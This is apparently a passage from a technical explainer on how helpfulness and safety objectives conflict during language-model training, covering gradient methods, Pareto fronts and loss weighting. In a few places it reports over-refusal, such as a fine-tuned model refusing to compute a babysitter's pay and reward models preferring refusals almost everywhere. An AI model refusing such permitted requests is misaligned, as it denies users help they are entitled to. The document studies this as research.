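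When both objectives are in training, PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other and adds the results. Here that gives (1.2, 4.4), while adding the original gradients gives (1, 3). The longer PCGrad step overshoots and raises the capability loss by 0.24, whereas the plain sum would have lowered it by 0.10. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) discusses a theorem that guarantees PCGrad an advantage over equal weighting for two tasks only if their gradients conflict strongly enough. Chen and colleagues instead apply a clipped form of conflict-averse gradient descent directly to preference pairs. They report better trade-offs than earlier methods in safety training on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

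### Why "no conflict" does not mean "no cost"

Suppose earlier training has brought the model to a minimum of the capability loss. The capability gradient is zero there, so its inner product with any safety gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined. A researcher checking for conflict would find none, even though the safety step in the example would still raise the capability loss by 0.4, all from curvature. Only a step along a flat direction would not raise the capability loss, and null-space methods try to find such directions.

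After one step of safety training, the capability gradient is (2, −2), directly opposite to the safety gradient, so their cosine is −1. Measuring the cosine only before safety training would miss this conflict. Real models are rarely at an exact minimum, but the closer they are to one, the less useful the initial cosine is for detecting this kind of conflict.

A safety step can raise the capability loss even when the safety and capability gradients point in exactly the same direction. If the safety gradient were (9, 3), it would be three times the capability gradient of (3, 1). The slope term would be −3.0 and the curvature term +4.5, so the step would overshoot the minimum and raise the capability loss by 1.5.

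These examples assume exact gradients, but in practice researchers estimate each gradient from a sample of prompts. Independent noise doesn't change the inner product on average, but it makes both estimated gradients longer, which pulls the cosine towards zero. If the noise in each is three times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.45 will appear as about −0.045. In small models, gradients can also agree by accident. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), the cosine between one task's gradient and the gradient from unrelated text was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters, and nearly zero (± 0.02) in one with a billion.

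The optimizer also changes the direction of the step. Adam, which most language-model training uses in some form, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If it divided the first entry of the original safety gradient by 4 and left the second alone, the step direction would become (−0.5, 2). Its inner product with the capability gradient would be +0.5, so the conflict would disappear without any projection. If Adam instead divided the second entry of the projected gradient by 4, the result would be (−0.8, 0.6), with an inner product of −1.8, and the conflict that PCGrad had removed would return. The cosine between raw gradients may therefore describe a different step from the one the optimizer takes.

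### How well the cosine predicts interference

Royer and colleagues counted conflicting gradients throughout the training of image models. Models with very many conflicts usually performed badly, but at lower levels the number of conflicts did not track performance. Conflicts also often became more common late in training, while the loss was still falling. This makes sense, since the improvements that all objectives share run out first, and at a Pareto-stationary point the remaining gradients oppose each other. The count also depended on the training settings. On one dataset, changing the learning rate produced at least nine times as much variance in the count as changing the size of the network.

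More recent work on images found that examples with conflicting gradients can be more useful for training. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (Jung, Kang and Han, 2026) studied 1,000 images and found that those on which the tasks' gradients agreed more tended to reduce the loss less after training. The images with conflicting gradients may have been harder, with more loss left to remove. Still, avoiding such images when choosing what to label produced worse models than ignoring conflict.

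For language models, the most useful comparison is between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic or programming and compared the total change in its weights. The weight changes from supervised training on different tasks mostly had cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 1, yet the training damaged other abilities. Supervised training on mathematics raised accuracy on MATH500 from 82.0% to 84.4% but cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 31% to 15%. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the cosine similarities were around 0.00001, about what two random directions would give in a model of that size. Training on mathematics with GRPO raised MATH500 accuracy to 85.6%, and accuracy on logic puzzles was 33%.

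Zhu and colleagues attribute the small overlap partly to how GRPO computes advantages. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, any gradient direction that all the answers share cancels out. The size of the changes may matter as much as their direction. The supervised changes were about 250 times as large as the GRPO changes, so with equal curvature their second-order effect would be about 60,000 times as large.

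Mixing the four tasks in one supervised stage avoided the damage and improved all four scores. The experiment included no safety data, but it gives a reason to expect that a separate stage of supervised refusal training would interfere with helpfulness more than a safety reward would.

In reinforcement learning, two abilities can interfere with each other even when their gradients are nearly orthogonal. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) reports this for reasoning and tool use, whose gradients were largely orthogonal. Gradients can also conflict on individual parameters when their overall cosine is high. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), gradients from different wordings of the same task had consistently positive cosines, yet many of their entries had opposite signs. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 but opposite signs for the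 second parameter. A single cosine for the whole network can therefore hide a conflict in the part that matters most.

### Conflict in individual attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in attention heads, the small units in each layer that control which earlier words influence the next one. Their method, Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST), gives each head h a score:

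C(h) = ½ [1 − cos(h)] × S(h)

The cosine compares the head's gradient on 500 MMLU questions with its gradient on 500 harmful prompts. To find the sensitivity S(h), the researchers switched the head off and measured how much MMLU accuracy and refusals changed. S(h) is above 1 if the head ranks higher among all heads for its effect on MMLU than for its effect on refusals.

The researchers sorted the heads of three models into quarters by this score. They then fine-tuned one quarter at a time on 10,000 supervised safety examples, half of them harmless requests. Each cell below gives average accuracy on four capability tests, followed by the average share of attacks that the model resisted:

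| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

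Training the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict preserved 5 to 19 points more capability than training the quarter with the highest conflict on the same data. But training a random quarter came within four points of the lowest-conflict quarter on every model, so most of the improvement over training all the heads came from training fewer of them.

PCGrad recovered much of the lost capability but reduced the safety gain on two of the models, from 31 points to 20 on Qwen and from 23 to 9 on Mistral.

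After training on all heads, Llama's GSM8K accuracy fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, but not all of the drop was due to lost knowledge. In the examples Cai and colleagues give, the model skipped its working or refused to calculate a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes of work.

Cai and colleagues also tested the cosine without the sensitivity measure. Its correlation with the MMLU loss per point of safety gained was −0.13 on Llama, 0.52 on Qwen and 0.67 on Mistral, compared with at least 0.94 for the combined score. Each correlation rests on only four quarters, and with four points even a correlation of 0.94 falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The losses themselves are more informative. Here each cell gives the average drop on the four capability tests, followed by the drop on MMLU alone, in points:

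| Quarter trained, by cosine alone | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most opposed gradients | 8.8 / 5.8 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 9.9 / 9.8 |
| Second | 6.7 / 3.9 | 22.1 / 1.4 | 11.9 / 16.3 |
| Third | 7.0 / 4.3 | 24.2 / 1.8 | 5.8 / 3.1 |
| Most aligned gradients | 5.6 / 6.3 | 3.0 / 0.6 | 2.4 / 0.1 |

On all three models, the quarter of heads with the most aligned gradients gave the smallest average drop in capability. These heads preserved capability about as well as the quarter that the combined score selected, so the cosine contains useful information. But it ranked the other quarters poorly, and on Llama the most aligned heads caused the largest loss on MMLU.

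The result also depends on the capability test. When Cai and colleagues computed the combined score from GSM8K instead of MMLU, the lowest-conflict quarter was no longer the best one to train. On Llama, training it gave an average of 54.7%, compared with 62.1% for the quarter with the next-lowest scores. They suggest that switching off one head rarely breaks a long calculation, so the method underestimates how much reasoning depends on that head.

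### Shared neurons in reward models

Interference can begin before the language model's preference training, while the reward model is learning from human judgements. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on judgements of helpfulness, harmlessness or both, using six base models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and three random seeds. The reward models trained only on harmlessness learned to prefer refusals almost everywhere.

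Comparing the helpfulness-only models with the mixed models, which were trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, shows how adding harmlessness judgements affects helpfulness. Averaged over 17 helpfulness tests, the helpfulness-only models ranked 51.3% of the test items correctly and the mixed models 50.3%. The difference was much larger on harmless prompts that only look dangerous, where accuracy fell from 91.4% to 63.9%. Adding helpfulness judgements reduced accuracy on safety even more. On dangerous requests that call for a refusal, the harmlessness-only models were right 95.8% of the time and the mixed models 41.6%.

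Tanwar and Atanasova measure the interference by "retention", the share of test items that the mixed models got right out of those that at least one kind of specialised model got right. Retention was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests, compared with 50% for random guessing. This measure makes interference look worse than it is, because two specialists with opposite biases will between them get nearly every two-way choice right, which no single model could match.

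To see where the objectives overlap in the network, the researchers compared the most active tenth of neurons in the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models. About half were the same, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

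The damage shows that the shared neurons are important, but this could be because both objectives need the same information. To test this, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each kind of specialised model into the mixed one and scored whether the two substitutions changed accuracy in the same direction, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). On harmlessness tests the score was −0.50, compared with 0.38 for randomly chosen neurons, which is good evidence that the objectives use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests the corresponding scores were −0.04 and 0.09, too close to show much.

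An experiment on other tasks supports the idea that tasks interfere with each other through the components they share. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that freezing the components two tasks share, while fine-tuning the rest on one task, improved performance on the other compared with ordinary fine-tuning in every combination tested. The gains ranged from 2% to 84%. Freezing components also limits how much the model can change, which may account for part of the benefit.

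The problem may be smaller in larger reward models. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed models' accuracy on held-out judgements was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend.

### Conflict in individual preference pairs

With DPO, we can trace conflict between objectives to single training examples. Let m be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, so that the loss is −log σ(βm) when an objective ranks answer y⁺ above y⁻, and −log σ(−βm) when it ranks them the other way. The gradients of these two losses are multiples of ∇m with opposite signs. For a given pair of answers, the gradients of two objectives therefore have a cosine of 1 if the objectives favour the same answer and −1 if they don't.

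Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred answer scores higher on every objective. They prove a similar result for existing multi-objective versions of DPO, that adding a second objective opposes the first if and only if the pair is not reward-consistent. By their count, 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset, are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness.

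To test the idea, Xu and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model with DPO to be harmless, then trained it on helpfulness judgements from another dataset, UltraFeedback. This reverses the usual order of safety training, but the inner product is the same in either order, so to first order the same pairs conflict.

| Data in the helpfulness stage | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
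| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Newly built consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

The original consistent pairs preserved safety but produced only a fifth of the helpfulness gain, perhaps because there were fewer of them. For the last row, the researchers sampled eight new answers to each prompt and chose the consistent pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. This recovered nearly all the helpfulness gain with much less damage to safety. Much of the conflict therefore came from the answers in the dataset rather than the prompts.

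The proof covers one pair at a time and doesn't rule out interference between pairs. A pair that favours a frank answer about storing cleaning products could still weaken a refusal that the model learned from the flatmate request. The harmlessness test also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refuses too much scores well on it.

How often objectives conflict also depends on the kind of text. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared how two reward models ranked the same answers. The rankings systematically disagreed in dialogue, but on summaries their agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance.

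Removing every inconsistent pair would discard some of the most useful examples. For the flatmate request, a full answer and a refusal are inconsistent by definition, and a model needs such pairs to learn which objective should take priority. Xu and colleagues themselves found that putting back a small share of mildly inconsistent pairs, around 5–10%, could improve helpfulness with little loss of safety. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a request for help making a phishing website more sophisticated. A bare refusal scored −5.1 for helpfulness and 18.5 for harmlessness, while a refusal that offered legitimate guidance scored 11.8 and 12.3. A consistency filter would drop this pair, even though the pair could teach the model to refuse the harmful part and still be useful.

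## Pareto stationarity and model capacity

Training can avoid harming either objective only while some small step improves both. When no such step is left, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point. Several methods for training on conflicting objectives provably reach such a point. This doesn't guarantee a good compromise, because a Pareto-stationary model can be worse than another model on every objective. Even the best possible compromise can be less capable than a model trained without the safety objective.

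### Finding a step that improves every objective

Suppose training has k losses, with gradients g₁ to g_k. A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

α₁g₁ + … + α_k g_k = 0, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1

A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted sum of the losses, with nonnegative weights that aren't all zero, has zero slope in every direction. No direction can then slope downward for every loss, because the weighted sum would slope downward too. If no such weights exist, a small enough step in some direction lowers every loss.

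The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds that step. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, proved that it converges to a Pareto-stationary point when the losses are smooth. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. At each step, MGDA looks for the shortest vector that a weighted average of the gradients can give:

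minimize ‖α₁g₁ + … + α_k g_k‖²

If the minimum is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops. Otherwise, a small step against the shortest vector v lowers every loss, because v · gᵢ is at least ‖v‖² for every gradient. If v · gᵢ were smaller for one gradient, shifting some weight to that gradient would produce a vector shorter than v.

With two losses, the weight on g₁ has a simple formula, cut off at 0 and 1:

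α = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

The capability gradient (3, 1) and safety gradient (−2, 2) from the earlier example conflict. The formula gives α = 12/26, or about 0.46, so v is about (0.31, 1.54). The inner product of v with each gradient is about 2.46, so a small step against v lowers both losses at the same rate. A weighted sum with 90% of the weight on safety gives (−1.5, 1.9) instead, and a small step against that vector raises the capability loss.

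MGDA also stops whenever any one objective's gradient is zero, since putting all the weight on that gradient gives a zero vector. Ta (2024) shows that the algorithm can end at a point where one loss could still improve without worsening the other, and finds this problem common in multi-agent reinforcement learning. A safety reward under GRPO could cause the same problem. Its gradient vanishes when all the sampled answers are equally safe, and plain MGDA would then stop improving helpfulness too.

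### Stationary, optimal and costless

A model with one parameter x might have a capability loss of (x − 1)² and a safety loss of (x + 1)². Capability is best at x = 1 and safety at x = −1. At any point between them, weights of (1 + x)/2 on capability and (1 − x)/2 on safety make the gradients cancel, so every such point is Pareto stationary. Each is also Pareto optimal, because moving x in either direction increases one of the losses.

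| x | Capability loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 |

Training on capability alone ends at x = 1. Giving safety half the weight moves the model to x = 0, which is Pareto optimal but raises the capability loss from 0 to 1. With a safety weight of w, the capability loss is 4w², so a weight of 5% raises it by only 0.01 while reducing the safety loss by 0.39. A study that gives safety a small weight may therefore find no measurable loss of capability even though the objectives conflict, and its result wouldn't hold for a larger weight.

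MGDA would leave the model at x = 1 unchanged, because the capability gradient there is zero. It would stop at x = 1 if it started from x = 3, and at x = −1 if it started from x = −3. The compromise the developer gets therefore depends on the starting point. The developer also learns little about the alternatives from a single run. On images of two overlapping digits, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports one Pareto-stationary solution for MGDA and about 20 for a method designed to learn the whole front.

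Pareto-stationary points need not be optimal at all. Let the capability loss and the safety loss be the same function:

f(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32

This function has a deep valley at x = −2, where the loss is 0, and a shallow one at x = 1, where it is 27. The objectives agree completely, but training that starts at x = 2 and takes small steps ends in the shallow valley at x = 1. Both gradients are zero there, so the point is Pareto stationary, although the model at x = −2 has a lower value of both losses.

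A control trained on capability alone from the same starting point also ends with a loss of 27, so the safety objective has not raised the loss, although the model is far from optimal. If a different random seed takes the control into the deep valley instead, the comparison shows a large tax even though the two objectives never conflict. Better training could remove this kind of tax, but not the one at x = 0 in the earlier example.

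### How width can remove a trade-off

The losses (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² conflict because both depend on a single parameter. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a linear network with more capacity, which performs k regression tasks on the same inputs. A shared layer of q units processes each input, and each task has its own output head, which predicts a number from those units.

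If q is at least k, the shared layer can represent every task's best linear predictor at once. All the tasks then reach their best training loss together, so the Pareto front is a single point, and minimizing a weighted sum of the losses reaches it for any positive weights. If q is smaller than k, the tasks have to share too few units, and improving one task can make another worse.

Suppose two tasks have orthogonal (uncorrelated) best predictions. A single shared unit can represent the first task's prediction, the second's, or a mixture at an angle φ to the first. It explains a share cos²φ of the predictable variation in the first task and sin²φ in the second. These shares add up to 1, so any gain on one task comes with an equal loss on the other. With a second unit, the network explains all the predictable variation in both tasks.

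The one-unit case also shows that changing a loss weight can be a poor way to control the trade-off between two tasks. If one task has more than half the weight, the best choice is to serve only that task. At exactly half, every mixture is equally good. A developer who tried a range of weights would see the model jump from one extreme to the other and might conclude that no compromise exists.

Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal points when there are three or more tasks. Hu and colleagues prove that, at width 1, the achievable results for k tasks form a union of 2^(k−1) curved surfaces. A weighted sum can find a point only if a plane through it has all the achievable results on one side. No such plane exists where the surfaces meet in an inward crease, so weighted sums can't find the points there.

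At width 1, they show, weighted sums can reach the whole front if flipping the signs of some tasks' predictions leaves no two tasks negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, they can't reach it otherwise. Flipping one sign is always enough for two tasks, so this failure needs at least three. Here are the shares explained for three equally sized tasks with a correlation of −0.2 between each pair:

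| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, favouring task 1 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| One unit, balanced | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Two units, equal weights | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Three units | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The balanced one-unit model is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. Whatever the weights, at least one task has a third of the total weight. A model that favours this task scores at least 0.40 on the weighted sum, which is higher than the balanced model's 0.36.

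Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a robot arm. They trained one-unit networks to predict three torques, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network did well on only one or two of the tasks, whereas MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle. The network was deliberately tiny, and they acknowledge that weighted sums often match or beat specialised methods in tests on larger networks.

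### Why size may not settle the matter for language models

Language models have billions of parameters, so they might have enough capacity to be both helpful and safe without trading one off against the other. Some evidence fits this idea. Bai and colleagues found that preference training lowered small models' scores on many tests but hardly affected large models' scores. In Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models, the gap between mixed and specialised models shrank as model size increased in one family, but not in another.

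*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes a stronger claim, reporting that width can eliminate the alignment tax. Its benchmark scores were negatively correlated within each of five model families, but dividing them by the model's width made the correlations positive. In the Pythia family, the correlation went from −0.99 to +0.96. Dividing both scores by the same number can produce this change by itself. For example, three models with widths of 1, 2 and 4 might score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 on one benchmark and 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 on another. The correlation between these scores is −1. After division by width it is +0.998, although the trade-off is unchanged.

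Hu and colleagues' result depends on each task having its own output head, which lets the network give different answers to the same input. A language model has to give one answer to the flatmate request. If helpfulness and safety rank two answers in opposite orders, the sum of their DPO losses, −log σ(βm) − log σ(−βm), can't fall below 2 log 2, or about 1.39, however wide the network is. More capacity can let the model train on the flatmate request without changing its answer about the cupboards, but it can't make full instructions for poisoning someone safe.

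Hu and colleagues' result for non-linear networks also concerns training loss. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of nk units can exactly fit the labels of n training examples on k tasks. The proof works for any labels, even random ones, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on new inputs.

To see how a trade-off can vanish in training and reappear later, suppose that a model refuses when this score is above 0.5:

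score = θ₁ + θ₂ × (how alarming the wording is, from 0 to 1)

The training data contain a harmful request with alarming wording (alarm level 1), which should score 1, and a harmless one with plain wording (alarm level 0), which should score 0. Setting θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1 fits both perfectly, so the training losses show no conflict. But a harmless question about poisonous gas, with an alarm level of 0.8, now scores 0.8 and gets a refusal. Before safety training, when both parameters were zero, the model would have answered it.

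Apart from the wide non-linear case, the theory covers only linear networks with squared error, and when the tasks compete it covers only widths of 1 and k − 1. It's also unclear what k would be for a language model, whose parameters already support a very large number of skills. A KL penalty or a short training run can also keep even a large model from using its capacity.

### A convergence proof for conflicting preferences

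A developer usually wants a particular compromise, and MGDA gives no control over which one it reaches. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced CAGrad, which chooses each step from the vectors within a distance c‖g₀‖ of the average gradient g₀. It picks the one that maximizes the smallest improvement across the losses. Setting c to zero gives ordinary gradient descent, and letting it grow without limit gives MGDA. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the average loss goes to zero when c is below 1.

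Chen and colleagues call their version for preference pairs Reward-free Alignment for Conflicted Objectives (RACO). It replaces the average gradient with a sum that uses the developer's own weights. It also clips the correction, so that no objective counts for more in the correction than its assigned weight. Without clipping, CAGrad can give a low-priority objective far too much influence. In a toy example with two opposed DPO losses, the one with a weight of 5% received 69% of the correction. The losses after 100 steps were:

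| Method | Loss 1 (weight 5%) | Loss 2 (weight 95%) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Gradient descent on the weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The main theorem covers weights w, a step size η that is small enough, and any c below 1. After T steps, it bounds the smallest gradient of the weighted loss L_w seen so far:

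smallest ‖∇L_w‖² ≤ 2 L_w(θ₀) / ( η (1 − c²) T )

The bound shrinks to zero as training goes on, so any point where RACO settles is a stationary point of the weighted loss. Such a point is also Pareto stationary (Chen and colleagues write "Pareto critical"), because the developer's weights make the gradients cancel.

Plain gradient descent on the weighted sum, which is the case c = 0, has the same guarantee, and its bound is the tightest. The theorem shows that RACO still converges with its corrections, but not that the corrections lead to a better compromise. A second theorem proves that clipping speeds up progress on the weighted loss, but only compared with unclipped CAGrad. Neither theorem rules out that RACO makes one of the objectives worse. In the toy example, it raised the low-priority loss from 1.41 to 2.19.

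The case for RACO over a weighted sum therefore depends on its experiments. One set used 92,858 pairs of summaries labelled for quality and conciseness. In 60% of the pairs, the higher-quality summary was also the longer one. On 2,000 held-out pairs, methods based on weighted sums generally improved the more heavily weighted objective and worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

For safety, Chen and colleagues trained four models on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 then compared the answers, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO's win rates against DPO with a plain weighted sum were:

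| Helpfulness weight | Qwen3-4B Instruct | Qwen3-4B Base | Gemma3-4B Instruct | Gemma3-4B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 64.5% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 70.5% |

RACO won more than half the time in ten of the twelve comparisons. But the published rates are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half a win. With so few prompts, two equally good models could easily produce any rate between 39% and 61%, and only three of the twelve rates fall outside that range. The results favour RACO overall, but Chen and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and they tuned c, a setting that a plain weighted sum doesn't have, separately for different models. They measured only helpfulness and harmlessness, so the experiments can't show whether RACO preserves other abilities, such as mathematics.

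Chen and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the theory. Reaching a Pareto-stationary point does not imply that the model is Pareto optimal. The proof assumes exact gradients over the whole dataset, but training uses small batches, whose noise can change which objectives the method clips. The proof also assumes that gradients change at a bounded rate. *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* reports that Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, typically violate that assumption. The paper proves that MGDA converges under a weaker condition, but its proof doesn't cover RACO's clipped steps.

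The last gap is between the empirical front, the best trade-offs on the training pairs, and the population front, the best trade-offs on unlimited data of the same kind. Chen and colleagues do not show that the empirical front approaches the population front as the dataset grows, or how many pairs a developer would need for the two to be close. A model can fit the quirks of its training pairs, which makes the empirical front look better than the trade-offs users will get.

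Small samples can also make a front look worse than it is. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimated a different kind of front, the highest reward a model can reach at each level of KL divergence from its starting point. The estimates consistently understated the achievable reward when they used 10 or 100 sampled answers per prompt. Those using 1,000 and 10,000 were nearly the same as each other.

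## Loss weights and reward scales

Tracing a front takes many trained models, because each choice of loss weights produces only one. The usual method is scalarization, which means training on a fixed weighted sum of the objectives:

L(θ) = (1 − w) · L_help(θ) + w · L_safe(θ)

A model that minimizes this sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive, because any model that was at least as good on both losses and better on one would have a lower sum. The weights also determine how much one loss must fall to offset a rise in the other. With w = 0.2, the helpfulness loss counts four times as much as the safety loss, so a rise of 0.1 in the helpfulness loss must be offset by a fall of at least 0.4 in the safety loss.

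A single training run gives one point on the trade-off curve between helpfulness and safety and, at best, the slope of the curve at that point. It can't show how much helpfulness a developer would lose by doubling the safety weight w, or whether another method would have been more helpful at the same level of safety.

If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped), every point on the Pareto front minimizes some weighted sum of them, so trying enough weights will trace the whole front. Neural network losses aren't convex, so optimizers such as MGDA and PCGrad could find better solutions than a weighted sum does.

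### Special optimizers against tuned weights

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues at Google trained small models to translate English into French and one other language: Chinese, German or Romanian. They varied the loss weights by changing the share of French examples from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. They tried six learning rates for each share, training 54 models per pair of target languages.

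They compared these models with models trained using five special optimizers, for the same number of steps and with the same batch size. Besides MGDA and PCGrad, they tested GradNorm, which adjusts the weights based on gradient sizes and each task's rate of progress, IMTL, which takes a step at the same angle to every gradient, and random loss weighting, which draws new weights at every step.

None of the five special optimizers did better than the tuned weighted sums. With Chinese and German, each fell on the front already found with weighted sums, so a suitable fixed weight would have given the same result. Xin and colleagues also tracked the effective weights of four of the optimizers, and in most runs these barely changed. The researchers had chosen small models to make the tasks compete and give the special optimizers a better chance.

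Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut the training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. A model with four times as many layers, trained with a weighted sum, ran at about the same speed and improved both translations.

Poor tuning may explain many of the clear gains that earlier papers reported from special optimizers. Researchers often try only three learning rates, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated nine searches of this kind, multiplying all three rates by a number from 1 to 9, and compared the best result from each search. The standard deviation between searches was 6 to 7 times that between random seeds at a fixed learning rate. Error bars from repeated seeds can therefore make a difference look reliable when it came from a lucky learning rate.

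On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to recognize, Sener and Koltun reported an average error of 8.25% for MGDA and 9.62% for a weighted sum. Xin and colleagues tuned both methods extensively and found the reverse order, with 9.53% for MGDA and 9.23% for the weighted sum. They also noticed that many published figures resembled their own results on the validation data, which make methods look better than they are because researchers use that data to choose settings.

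Averaging scores across tasks can also mislead. MGDA beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score and Chinese for 10%, but lost to both when the two languages counted equally. The optimizers had stopped at different points on the same Pareto front, and which point looked best depended on the weights in the average. A single score that averages helpfulness and safety can mislead in the same way.

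All these experiments used supervised learning, so they bear more directly on DPO and supervised refusal training than on a safety reward.

### Conflicts that vanish on test data

When French was paired with Romanian, by contrast, the training losses formed a clear front, on which improving one language made the other worse, but there was no such front on test data. A weight of about 0.3 on Romanian and 0.7 on French gave the best test result for both languages. The special optimizers, which stayed near equal weights, did significantly worse.

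Overfitting is the likely reason. The Romanian dataset had only 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. At the published batch size and number of steps, a full run with equal weights would go through the Romanian data more than 300 times. Beyond some point, more repetition lowers the Romanian training loss without improving translations of new text. It also takes training away from French, so reducing the weight on Romanian helps both languages.

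The same could happen with a safety objective. Safety datasets are often small, so with a large safety weight the model may mostly memorize them. A smaller weight could then improve both safety and helpfulness on new prompts, even if the two gradients conflict throughout training. Safety data might also keep a model from overfitting a narrow set of helpfulness judgements. Royer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image models, where joint training generally didn't beat separate training on the training data, even when it did on test data.

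If helpfulness improves after a developer adds a safety objective, the gain may be real. But ordinary regularization (any technique that limits overfitting, such as stopping training earlier) might have helped the control just as much.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that regularization could explain much of the apparent advantage of special multi-task optimizers. The researchers added the losses with equal weights and used standard techniques such as early stopping and a penalty on large parameters. No special optimizer consistently beat this method on three image benchmarks, or in reinforcement learning on 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks. With 50 tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA, two of the special optimizers.

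When Kurin and colleagues removed the regularization, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the special optimizers. Some of these optimizers seem to limit overfitting by not fully minimizing the training loss. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, and late in training both MGDA and IMTL had higher training losses than the plain sum. They present this as only a partial explanation and accept that the plain sum may fail in settings they didn't test.

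Royer and colleagues found that the best loss weights were rarely equal, even on a benchmark scored by the plain average of the training losses. Xin and colleagues found that, on a street-scene dataset where one loss was about ten times the other, most of the best trade-offs gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2.

Hu and colleagues proved that, in small linear networks, no weights can reach some balanced compromises. The experiments behind the two defences of weighted sums don't fully answer this objection. The translation models had only two tasks, and the unreachable points in the proof occur only with three or more. Kurin and colleagues tested many tasks but mostly scored models by their average performance, and a balanced compromise can have a lower average than a lopsided one. A developer who balances several objectives in a model with little spare capacity may therefore need something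 other than a weighted sum. For helpfulness and safety alone, a well-tuned weighted sum is the baseline that other methods should improve on.

### Nominal and effective weights

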